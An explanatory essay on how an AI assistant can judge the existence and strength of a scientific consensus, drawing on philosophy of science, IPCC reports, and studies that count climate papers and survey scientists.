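# How an AI can find out what scientists agree on, and how firmly

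## What is a scientific consensus, and why must an AI locate one?

A scientific consensus is agreement on a specific claim by the great majority of the researchers competent to judge it. The usual example is that humans are the main cause of recent global warming. Such agreement builds up slowly, through publication, replication, conferences and argument. People outside a field rely on it because they cannot check the research themselves, and many of them now ask an AI assistant questions such as "Is it settled that humans are causing global warming?" The assistant runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions.

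The user could be asking what the temperature records, the ice cores and the physics show, what climate scientists believe, or whether humans are in fact causing the warming. All three answers agree in this case, so it hardly matters which one the user meant, but on other topics they can differ. A large and careful trial can show that a treatment works long before most doctors have heard of it. Scientists can also reach a consensus for reasons other than the evidence. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, points to documented cases of this, and to consensus theories that turned out to be badly wrong at their core.

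According to the glossary at Skeptical Science, a website about climate myths, "The consensus is not evidence of global warming". The consensus grew out of the evidence over more than a century. Agreement among experts can still serve as second-hand evidence for a layperson, provided the experts reached it in the right way. But an assistant should know whether it is saying that nearly all climate scientists accept a claim or that the claim is true.

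Someone who asks whether a claim is settled is asking, at least in part, whether scientists agree on it. A strong enough model might weigh the evidence itself, and may do that well on some questions, but it can't find out what scientists think by reasoning about ice cores, so it has to look for that information elsewhere.

### How much agreement, and whose

No percentage marks the point where a consensus begins. Dellsén calls a 51 to 49 split a mere majority, but thinks requiring 100 per cent would rule out many perfectly good uses of the word. He uses "unanimity" for full agreement, "dissent" for disagreement with an existing consensus, and "dissensus" for the opposite of consensus, which is widespread disagreement across a large group. A consensus can therefore exist alongside dissent, and naming three critics does not show that it is missing. He thinks the amount of agreement needed depends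 on the context, so an assistant does better to give the level of agreement, where somebody has measured it, than to force the answer into yes or no.

Deciding who counts as competent is harder. Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, told the news site Coda Story about his plan for an institute that polls the world's scientists. His team had to debate whether a former nurse who now gives health lectures at universities is a scientist, and how to treat the votes of a meteorologist and a paediatrician on a climate question. One option was to give them equal votes but show each discipline's result separately, which would at least let readers see how the specialists voted. Dellsén describes a case that no headcount would catch, in which only a minority of a field supports a theory, but that minority includes everyone whose work shapes what the field investigates and publishes. He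 thinks it seems natural to say that such a field has reached a consensus.

Consensus can be defined as shared belief, but belief comes in degrees, so Dellsén also defines a "credence-consensus". A group has a credence-consensus on a claim when, for some small margin ε, there is a number c such that a sufficiently high proportion of the group put the claim's probability between c − ε and c + ε. The number c need not be close to 1. If nearly all specialists put a claim at about 50 per cent, they agree that the question is open, and it would be wrong to describe them as divided.

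Scientists can also accept a theory without believing it, treating it as true to make predictions or explain results while privately considering it speculative. A large number of papers that build on a theory is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it seems.

### Consensus attaches to claims

A scientific field contains thousands of claims, and researchers are much surer of some than of others, so the question of whether "climate science" is settled has no answer.

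The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *Climate Change 2021*, the panel's summary for policymakers, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The amount is less certain. Their best estimate of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 is 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. They use "main driver" for a cause responsible for more than half of a change, and even the bottom of their range is more than half of the 1.06°C of warming observed over that period.

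Projections of rainfall in a particular place are less certain. The IPCC's *Technical Summary*, from the same assessment, projects less rain in the western Sahel and more along the Guinea Coast, but with only medium confidence, the middle of the panel's five levels. A drier future for Cape Town also gets medium confidence. Global climate models agree on that projection, but confidence is limited because the links between greenhouse gases, a large-scale pattern of southern winds and drought in the city are not consistent across different periods of observation and in simulations. The models show no consensus on whether El Niño's swings in sea temperature will grow over this century. Agreement among computer models is also different from agreement among scientists.

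The gap exists because natural variation is stronger in a single region than in the global average, and it can hide human influence on rainfall for decades. Uncertainties in the observations, the models and the outside influences on climate are also larger for a single region.

A user in Senegal who asks whether climate change in the region is settled needs at least two answers. The IPCC's *Regional fact sheet* for Africa states with high confidence that human-induced climate change is the dominant driver of the continent's warming. For the monsoon, it projects more rain over the central Sahel and less over the far west. An assistant that gives one answer for the whole field will either overstate the certainty of the rainfall projection or understate the certainty about what is warming the planet.

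An assistant also has to word the claim precisely before it looks for a consensus, because small changes of wording matter. "Humans have contributed to the warming", "humans are the main cause" and "humans caused all of it" are three claims of increasing strength, and a scientist could accept the weakest and reject the strongest. Vickers had a similar problem in June 2022, when he emailed scientists at Durham to ask whether they agreed that colours do not exist in the external world, a point he thought textbook science had settled. He told Coda Story that the scientists argued fiercely about what the words meant, and that the data were nearly worthless.

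### Answering from training and answering by retrieval

During training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It can then answer a user's question from what it learned, but that answer cannot draw on anything published after the training cutoff, the date on which the text ends. The alternative is retrieval, in which software looks up documents when the user asks the question and adds them to the model's input.

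*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. This does no harm for a fact like the capital of France, but it is a problem for scientific consensus, because the number of documents that repeat a claim is not a measure of how many experts accept it. Specialists write a tiny share of what is on the internet. A rumour can spread to ten thousand pages while the review that refutes it appears on one, and old pages stay online after the experts have changed their minds.

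In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) took twelve pairs of keywords for disputed or debunked medical links, such as vaccines and autism, and estimated how often documents in openly available training collections support or refute each link. They also questioned models, both directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and with the false claim built in ("How does X cause Y?"). A non-negligible share of the documents supported the claims, and models could repeat them. An exploratory analysis in *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) similarly found that, when misinformation was phrased with uncertainty, models were more likely to treat a statement as not false if its estimated frequency was higher. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

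*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer the correct answer even though their training text often contradicts itself. Copying the frequencies in that text can produce some of this apparent preference. Suppose half of the documents on a question give the right answer and the other half are split equally among N wrong answers. A model that only copies those frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. With five wrong answers, each gets 0.1, so the right answer is the most probable even though half of the documents are wrong.

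The advantage vanishes when N is 1, meaning that everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. This is often the case with popular myths. People who think vaccines cause autism all repeat that claim, rather than each blaming vaccines for something different. The effect may therefore help least on the questions where the public most needs to know what experts think. Some truths also sound false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses the example that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and describes models that switch back and forth during training between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

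Retrieval lets a model read work published after its training cutoff and gives the user sources to check, but it does not find a consensus by itself. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) distinguishes checking a claim against one document from checking it against passages drawn from the scientific literature as a whole. Only the broader check bears on consensus, and a single abstract is an unreliable substitute for it, even when an expert chose the abstract. A model that searches the web and reads only the top result has done the narrower check, however good that result is.

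The model also has to judge what it retrieves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to fail. A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or it can rate the source sensibly and then ignore that rating when it answers. Larger and newer models are better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing the reliability of sources.

### Overstatement and false balance

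An assistant can misjudge a consensus in two ways. It can overstate certainty by presenting a claim as more settled than it is, as in "Scientists agree that Cape Town will become drier", a projection to which the IPCC assigns medium confidence. It can also create false balance by presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence or expert opinion heavily favors one, as in "Some researchers link smoking to cancer, while others question the link."

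The smoking sentence is awkward because each half could be literally true. Vickers told Coda Story that the tobacco industry found it too easy in the twentieth century to make the story look two-sided. He guesses that a global poll would have found perhaps 2 per cent of scientists on the industry's side. Nicole Grove, who edits a journal on misinformation at Harvard, told the same outlet that one can "always find someone with credentials who will take on any position". So a model that looks for one page on each side will find both on almost any subject.

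Journalists faced this problem before AI developers did. In The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard site for reporters, the political scientist Eric Merkley urges them to routinely point out when experts broadly agree, since many people get information on these issues only from the news. The advice also applies to AI assistants, but following it requires knowing where experts agree. A general instruction to hedge more or be more decisive can't replace that knowledge, because the model would then hedge on settled questions such as the harms of smoking, or sound sure about uncertain ones such as rain in Cape Town.

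### What each kind of source measures

To get the level right, an assistant needs sources that have already gathered the opinions or the evidence. These sources measure different things, and philosophers disagree about which of these should be called consensus. Vickers wants to measure what individual scientists think. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a survey that does this. In its simplest form, a coordinator at each institution emails the scientists there, and each of them rates a single statement on a five-point scale.

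James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, objected in Coda Story that science does not work by equal votes. He said that a scientific institution that wants to take a position usually has a subcommittee write a report rather than poll its members. IPCC reports follow this approach. Experts and governments reviewed three drafts of the 2021 report and sent in more than 70,000 comments, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, and government delegates then agreed on the short summary line by line. The result is a negotiated group judgment, which may be more cautious or more carefully worded than anything the group's members would say alone.

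| Kind of source | How it comes about | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists | Researchers ask scientists whether they accept a stated claim | Opinions |
| Paper count | Researchers sort published papers by whether they accept or reject a claim | Papers |
| Meta-analysis | Researchers pool the results of several studies into one estimate | Effect sizes |
| Assessment report | A body convenes experts, who review the research and agree on a text | Negotiated judgments |
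| Encyclopedia | Editors summarise published sources under the encyclopedia's rules | Negotiated judgments, by editors who need not be experts |
| AI literature tool | Software retrieves papers, and a language model sorts or summarises them | Papers, as the model interprets them |

Two of these sources can seem to conflict when they are measuring different things. A supplement might reliably lower blood pressure, but only by a trivial amount. A survey might then find that nearly every specialist agrees it has an effect, and a paper count might find the literature almost unanimous, while a meta-analysis would put the effect close to zero. An assistant that quoted only the survey to someone deciding whether to buy the supplement would report the consensus correctly but omit the size of the effect, which the buyer needs to know.

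## When is agreement among scientists a sign that they are right?

Nearly all biologists accept that humans evolved from earlier animals. One explanation is that humans did evolve, and biologists know this from studying the evidence. If that is the best explanation for their agreement, someone who has never looked at a fossil has a good reason to believe that humans evolved too. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. People often reason this way, for instance when they hear squeaking in the kitchen, find the cheese chewed and conclude that there is a mouse.

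Agreement among scientists doesn't show that they are right if something else explains it just as well. Scientists might have made the same mistake, or learned the same assumption from the same teachers. They might fear for their jobs, or the conclusion might suit whoever pays for the research. Soviet scientists risked the Gulag if they did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation, so their agreement with it was no evidence that it was true.

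Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, set out conditions for ruling out such explanations in a 2003 paper and applied them to historians in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* (2004). The group must be uncoerced, large enough, and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members share no interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement instead. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example: people who accept evolution include believers of many faiths and people of none, while creationists are nearly all American Protestants who read the Bible literally.

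The number of scientists who agree matters because people in a small group may share an influence that outsiders don't notice. Tucker imagines agreement among a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. He thinks a group of a few hundred researchers is usually large enough if they are spread over different places, institutions and professions. When an esoteric topic has only a handful of experts, they may well know the answer, but an outsider can't tell that from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning.

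### When unrelated biases point the same way

Tucker's argument depends on different people's biases favoring different conclusions. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, doubts that they always do. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Several unrelated things sustained that belief. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies sold antacids for a chronic illness and had little interest in a single course of antibiotics that would cure it. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and then cured himself to try to change his colleagues' minds.

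Tucker replies with an argument from probability. Suppose a community consists of several groups, each with its own bias. The probability that their biases lead them all to the same view is the product of the separate probabilities, so it shrinks with every group added. If each of ten groups had a 0.8 probability of being led to a view by its bias, all ten would be led to it only about 11 per cent of the time.

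Miller answers that this is the probability of complete agreement, which a consensus doesn't require. If each of 100 people has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is nearly 99 per cent. His example depends on the high individual chance, because at 60 per cent each, 90 people would almost never accept the claim. Biases can therefore produce a false consensus without a conspiracy, but they have to be strong and mostly push people in the same direction, as they did with ulcers. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014, and the two have not settled the matter.

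### Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus

Miller proposes his own conditions to exclude agreement for show, agreement that comes from misleading evidence or a shared prejudice, and agreement that is right by luck, as when someone reads the correct time off a broken watch.

His first condition is social calibration. The scientists must mean the same thing by their key terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so the signatories may have been agreeing to different things. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still meet the condition, because they all use the same mathematics. Their consensus covers only what their interpretations have in common.

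The second condition, apparent consilience of evidence, requires several kinds of evidence that all seem to support the claim. A pattern that shows up under different types of microscope is unlikely to come from a fault in one instrument. Miller thinks Tucker's varied group was a stand-in for this variety of evidence. Toxicologists study animals and epidemiologists study human populations, so their agreement usually rests on different kinds of evidence, but a socially mixed group can still rely on a single method. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because experts can reasonably disagree about how to weigh different kinds of evidence. However, the scientists must not ignore or suppress evidence that seems to contradict them.

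The third is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analyses. Tobacco companies then turn out to have helped pay for every study. The evidence looks as consistent as before, but the industry's money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Shared assumptions can also make agreement less trustworthy, even when no money is involved. *Convergence arguments in the philosophy of science* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks that researchers who all hold the same background assumptions are unlikely to notice how those assumptions affect their reasoning.

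Not everyone accepts that diversity is necessary. Miller's handbook chapter, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's view that stricter methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose and that too much diversity can interfere with them. A consensus can meet each of Miller's conditions to varying degrees. One that meets them poorly may still be correct, but the agreement then adds nothing to what the evidence already shows.

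### How many independent judgments are there?

If a thousand people blindly follow a guru, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the guru's opinion alone. The philosopher Alvin Goldman generalized from cases like this that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

Statistics offers a way to put a number on the loss. Suppose that each of n experts makes an estimate with some error, and that r is the average correlation between their errors. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

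n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0, a thousand experts count as a thousand. With r = 0.1, they count as 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Asking another thousand would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the thousand to about 91.

The formula assumes that the experts' errors are about equally large and average out to zero, so it leaves out any bias that pushes a whole field in one direction. It describes the precision of an average, not the probability that a majority is right. The correlation, r, is between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts who agree because they have all found the right answer may have made no common error. Nobody can measure errors while the truth is in doubt, so r is a guess for any open question.

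The formula also leaves out the fact that scientists who criticise each other's work make fewer mistakes, even though they become less independent. Miller raises this against Goldman, and adds that large groups can divide up the work and get further than isolated individuals. Ten careful judgments might be worth more than a thousand hasty ones. The formula does show that a large number of signatures or survey answers is weak evidence by itself.

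### Has a very strong consensus ever been overturned?

Miller's conditions require some knowledge of the evidence. In *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers advises outsiders to look only at the scientists, not the evidence. His test is whether at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call a claim a scientific fact. He maintains that claims that pass will last as long as science does and that nobody has ever overturned one. His examples include the claims that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy and that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. A claim that misses the threshold may still be true.

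The rejection of continental drift looks like a counterexample. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea until evidence from the ocean floor changed their minds in the 1960s. A writer for Inside Science remembers a geology course at Emory University in the late 1950s that taught the origin of the continents with complete confidence. Within a decade, new research had shown that the textbook's account of it was "flat wrong".

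Vickers examined this case too and, according to Glenn Branch's 2024 review, *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, concluded that the belief in fixed continents had met neither the 95 per cent threshold nor the diversity requirement. That is plausible, since Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa had defended drift for decades. But the student at Emory could not have learned this from a confident textbook, and neither could a language model trained on similar textbooks. The case is stronger evidence against judging consensus by the tone of a text than against Vickers's rule.

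Continental drift later became the consensus. In Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers responds to the suspicion that this was groupthink by pointing out that instruments can now track the continents as they move. The new consensus was therefore right, but this one success doesn't establish that 95 per cent agreement would have been enough to know that before those measurements.

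Vickers's diversity requirement is a weaker part of his case. Physicists before 1900 were very sure of classical physics, but he excludes that example because about 99 per cent of them were men. Branch objects that the requirement is for diversity of perspectives, which Vickers never defines, and that an all-male field doesn't automatically lack it. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, wonders whether scientists could have agreed on any facts before universities admitted women. If Vickers can tighten the requirement to exclude any awkward case, a perfect record is less impressive. The history supports the more modest conclusion that scientists rarely overturn a specific claim once agreement on it is this strong and broad.

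In *Consensus in Science*, Miriam Solomon (2001) denies that consensus has any special connection with truth, and points to many cases of scientific progress without it. In her later work she counts a consensus as justified only when one theory has all the empirical success and its rivals have none. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* replies that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, her own model case. A standard that strict is little use to someone deciding which scientific claims to rely on today.

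### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Scientists often arrive at a theory by ruling out its competitors, which works only if the theories they considered included the truth or something close to it. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) raises this problem, and polling more scientists cannot solve it. The physicist Pierre Duhem expressed a version of the same worry when he asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*).

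Scientists may agree on a wrong theory because none of them has thought of the right one. A sceptic could say this about any theory, but Stanford supports the worry with historical evidence, as the blog post *Losing My Religion. The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* explains. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. Independent judgment doesn't prevent this, because a thousand experts who choose between theories A and B without speaking to each other will all miss theory C. Diversity might help somewhat, because people with different backgrounds may propose more theories.

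In a conference abstract that shares his book's title, *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers replies that for many of his examples we can be confident that no plausible alternative remains. Others concern things that people could in principle observe. His reply seems right for the shape of the Milky Way but less convincing for the deepest theories of physics, where Stanford's argument is strongest. Even there, much can survive a revolution. Physicists no longer accept Newton's mechanics as a complete account of motion, but at low speeds it gives the same descriptions as Einstein's theory, and engineers still use it for bridges. An assistant can be surer of the bridge calculation than of the theory's picture of space and time.

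### Visible and hidden dissent

Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, a little dissent should often make a layperson more confident in a consensus, although people who reject a consensus often present each dissenting scientist as evidence against it. He thinks agreement of about 97 per cent on human-caused global warming is plausibly stronger evidence than 100 per cent would be.

Miller calculates that if 100 people judge freely and each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, they will all accept it only about once in 170 cases. Perfect agreement therefore gives some reason to suspect that fear or deference produced it. A few dissenters are a sign that scientists were able to disagree and that most accepted the claim anyway. This argument applies only to marginal dissent, and it is weaker if an industry is paying the dissenters.

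A joint statement can hide disagreement among the experts who sign it. Miller recounts a case that the philosopher John Beatty described in 2006. Leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences, *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1956). It presented a consensus, although they disagreed seriously about safe levels of radiation. They worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. A signature on a joint text is therefore evidence of what an expert was willing to publish, which may differ from what the expert believes. One case doesn't show that such reports usually hide disagreement.

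### What to check behind an agreement figure

If an assistant finds that 97 per cent of experts accept a claim, it should first check who those experts were and exactly what statement they accepted. Members of one professional society in one country may have trained in the same few departments. The international survey network that Vickers and colleagues are building could reduce that problem, though respondents in forty countries may still have learned the claim from the same textbook.

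The assistant can't calculate how correlated scientists' errors are, but it can look for shared sources of error. It can check whether researchers with different methods and funders also agree, or whether the agreement goes back to one influential paper, as the mistaken consensus on ulcers partly did. When several reviews pool the same studies, the later ones add little evidence to the first.

It is harder to establish whether the experts could have disagreed. It helps if they answered anonymously, if critics publish in the field's journals and keep their jobs, or if a report records minority views. Vickers's rule of thumb is that substantial debate is usually easy to find where agreement is below 95 per cent, and serious opposition is very hard to find where it is higher. Mößner doubts that laypeople can tell which conferences and journals to look at, or that journals are as reliable a guide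 as Vickers supposes. An AI can search far more of them than a person can, but the results will look much the same whether nobody disagrees or nobody dares to. If careers or large sums of money depend on the answer and the search finds no dissent, the AI should examine the evidence for the claim before treating the agreement as a reason to believe it.

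## What do surveys of scientists and counts of papers measure?

The best-known statistic about scientific opinion is that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. One of its main sources is a count of papers published in 2013 by John Cook and his colleagues. They searched the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for "global climate change" and "global warming". They had 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 after dropping those that were not peer-reviewed, were not about climate or had no abstract.

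Twenty-four volunteers, recruited through the Skeptical Science website, then rated the abstracts on a scale from 1 to 7, seeing only the title and abstract of each paper. An abstract got a 1 if it stated that humans are the main cause of recent warming, a 2 if it treated human-caused warming as a fact without giving the human share, and a 3 if it only implied a human cause, for instance by discussing how soil could store carbon to limit climate change. A 4 meant no position, and 5 to 7 were increasingly explicit rejections. Nearly every abstract had two raters. They disagreed at first on a third of the ratings, and another person settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

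Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) break down the result in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*. They counted 64 abstracts at level 1, 922 at level 2 and 2,910 at level 3, which makes 3,896 endorsements. Another 78 abstracts rejected human-caused warming and 40 called the cause uncertain. The remaining 7,930, about two thirds of the total, took no position. The 97 per cent is the 3,896 endorsements divided by the 4,014 abstracts left after excluding those that took no position.

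### Changing the denominator

If one divides by all 11,944 abstracts instead, only 32.6 per cent endorse the claim that humans are causing warming. If one counts every abstract that does not reject the claim, the figure is 99.3 per cent. If one counts only the 73 abstracts that put the human share of warming above or below half, 88 per cent of them put it above. All these figures are correctly calculated from the same data.

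Authors may leave a claim out of an abstract because they take it for granted. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) cites James Powell's argument that Cook's method would fail to find a consensus on plate tectonics, since few geologists bother to say they accept it. Some of Cook's co-authors replied that a paper about sea-floor spreading would count as an implicit endorsement of plate tectonics.

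Lynas and colleagues drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published between 2012 and 2020. They set aside 282 that were not climate research and found four sceptical abstracts among the other 2,718. Their headline figure counts every paper with no stated position as part of the consensus, which Cook's did not.

| How to calculate the share | Cook's 2013 count | Lynas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
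| Endorsing, out of abstracts that are not silent | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Endorsing, out of all climate abstracts | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Not rejecting, out of all climate abstracts | 99.3% | 99.85% |

Agreement rose between the two counts on both of the usual measures, but by less than the gap between Cook's 97.1 per cent and the later 99.85 per cent. The teams also used different search terms, so even figures in the same row are only roughly comparable.

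Both counts are of papers, not people, so a prolific scientist can contribute fifty papers to a count and a retired one none. The Conversation's *The 97% climate consensus is over* nevertheless reported the later result as the share of climate scientists who endorse the evidence. In Cook's data, counting authors instead of papers raises the figure from 97.1 to 98.4 per cent, because the papers that rejected human-caused warming had fewer authors on average.

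### Tol's objections

The economist Richard Tol has no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause, but he argues in Tol (2014), *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, that Cook's team failed to demonstrate it. He estimated from how often the volunteers disagreed that 6.7 per cent of the final ratings were still wrong, and that correcting them would lower the consensus to 91 per cent.

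This calculation assumes that errors move abstracts between levels in the same way whatever level they start at. Cook and colleagues point out that this assumption turns 293 silent abstracts into rejections, although the study found only 78 rejections. In practice, when the volunteers disagreed about a silent abstract, its final rating was a rejection 1.8 per cent of the time. With the observed pattern of corrections, the consensus stays within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1 per cent. The 91 per cent figure is therefore wrong, and an assistant that finds it quoted should not present it as a rival estimate.

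Tol's point about relevance is better. Most of the papers in the sample were about the effects of climate change or policy, and an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what warms the planet. Among papers on methods and past climates, which he considers more relevant, he found about 93 to 94 per cent agreement, compared with about 99 per cent among the rest. The published reply does not address this. Tol describes the 97 per cent as a vote of confidence by the wider field of climate researchers in the smaller group who study the causes, which seems fair.

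He also objected to the search terms. When he dropped "global" from "global climate change", he found 53,359 papers, so the original search had missed about three quarters of them. He could not tell which way this skewed the result. Lynas and colleagues dropped the word, and they say that most of the sceptical papers they found would not have turned up in a search like Cook's.

The 97 per cent figure is good evidence that climate papers treat humans as a cause of warming, but weaker evidence that they treat humans as the main cause, because Level 2 includes abstracts that say only that humans contribute.

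### Do sceptical papers hide behind neutral abstracts?

*Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), by researchers at several Israeli institutions, raises the further difficulty that an abstract may not reveal what the paper concludes. The researchers collected 50 papers that reject the view that humans caused most of the recent warming, and had two people rate the abstracts on the same scale. Of these abstracts, 54 per cent scored between 3 and 4, so Lynas's method would have counted them as supporting the consensus. The researchers suspect that sceptical authors tone down their abstracts to get past reviewers.

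They conclude that Lynas's data only place the consensus somewhere between 32 and 99.8 per cent, although they consider both ends unlikely. (The lower figure should be 31, because they count 47 endorsing papers that Lynas had set aside as not climate research.) But they also found that 54 per cent of sceptical papers have neutral or supportive abstracts, which allows a much better estimate. If that rate holds for Lynas's sample, the four papers with openly sceptical abstracts imply a total of about nine sceptical papers, or 0.3 per cent of the sample. For the consensus to fall to 95 per cent, about 97 per cent of sceptical papers would need to have neutral or supportive abstracts.

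As a second check, Cook's team asked 8,547 authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 did so, covering 2,142 papers. The volunteers had found 12 rejections and 791 endorsements among the abstracts of those papers, while the authors reported 39 rejections and 1,342 endorsements. Reading only the abstracts had missed both scepticism and agreement, so the consensus among papers with a position fell only from 98.5 to 97.2 per cent. Both checks point the same way, but they are rough, because the authors who replied may not be typical and four sceptical abstracts is a small number to calculate from.

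The two raters in *Ninety-Nine Percent?* gave the same score to only 42 per cent of the abstracts, which shows how subjective the scale can be. But these abstracts were unusually hard to rate. Cook's volunteers, who rated ordinary abstracts, agreed on about two thirds of them before any discussion. Language models can now rate far more abstracts, but they have to interpret the same vague sentences.

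### Asking the scientists

A survey can put the exact claim to people competent to judge it. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed Earth scientists and found between 91 and 100 per cent agreement that humans are causing warming, with agreement generally rising with expertise. Of the 153 respondents they independently confirmed as climate experts, 98.7 per cent said that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity. Every respondent who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years agreed.

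This survey is better evidence than the paper counts for the question most users have in mind. It covers people rather than papers, includes the word "mostly", and separates the specialists from everyone else. That separation makes a large difference. In a similar survey from 2009, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, 80 per cent of Earth scientists agreed, compared with 97.4 per cent of actively publishing climate scientists. The second group had fewer than eighty people.

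The largest test of the method so far used a much less controversial claim. In June 2023 the survey network that Peter Vickers leads from Durham asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* reports 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9 per cent. Of those who replied, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed.

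That looks low for something that hardly any scientist disputes. The team offers seven explanations besides real disagreement:

- Some people choose "neutral" as a way of not answering.
- Some hold, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt.
- Some find the statement too simple. One respondent said that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it.
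- Some enjoy being contrarian, or think that challenging accepted ideas is good for science.
- Some are careless or mischievous.
- "Strongly disagree" came first in the list of answers, which may have nudged a few people towards it.
- Local circumstances lowered the figure at a handful of institutions.

Vickers gave another reason in *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026), a news story in *Science*. He thinks many scientists chose "neutral" because they felt they lacked the expertise. Cook responded in the same story that polling too many kinds of scientists can undermine a survey. The mix of scientists seems to have made little difference here, since 93.5 per cent of the physicists agreed. Vickers still prefers broad surveys, because a narrow choice of experts can bias the sample and miss minority views.

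### What a figure of 93 per cent means

The team advises treating 93 per cent as a baseline. If this method gives 93 per cent for an obvious fact, another survey with the same method and similar wording doesn't need a higher figure to show a solid consensus. A result of 91 per cent would be hard to distinguish from near-unanimity, while 60 per cent would be a sign of real disagreement or doubt. The baseline doesn't apply to surveys with different wording or respondents, so it is no reason to think that COVID-19's viral cause is less certain than human-caused warming, for which the figure is 97 or 99 per cent.

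On this result, the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 would narrowly fail Vickers's own rule that a claim is safe once 95 per cent of scientists call it a fact. The score also depends on whether neutral votes are left out and whether "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" count double, so the same answers can produce four different percentages. The team concedes that whether a group of scientists has reached 95 per cent may be a bad question. These problems don't refute the rule, but they mean an assistant can't apply it by comparing a survey figure with 95.

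Wording can matter more than any of this. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 per cent agreed with the original statement. The invitation came from someone who introduced herself as a philosopher, and the statement's phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" can sound awkward to scientists in Argentina. Six months later, the team emailed 577 CONICET scientists a new statement in Spanish: scientific evidence shows us that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral.

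Besides the change in wording, fewer people answered the second survey, and the team sent no reminder, which may have left out some of the doubters. But the jump from 78 to 99 per cent is too large for a missing reminder to explain, and it is very unlikely that a fifth of these scientists had doubted the virus.

People who quote a result often change the wording again. Durham University's press release *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* reported the 93.2 per cent as agreement with the plain statement that a virus causes COVID-19. A scientist could accept that statement and still reject "beyond reasonable doubt", so an assistant that reads only the press release would understate the agreement.

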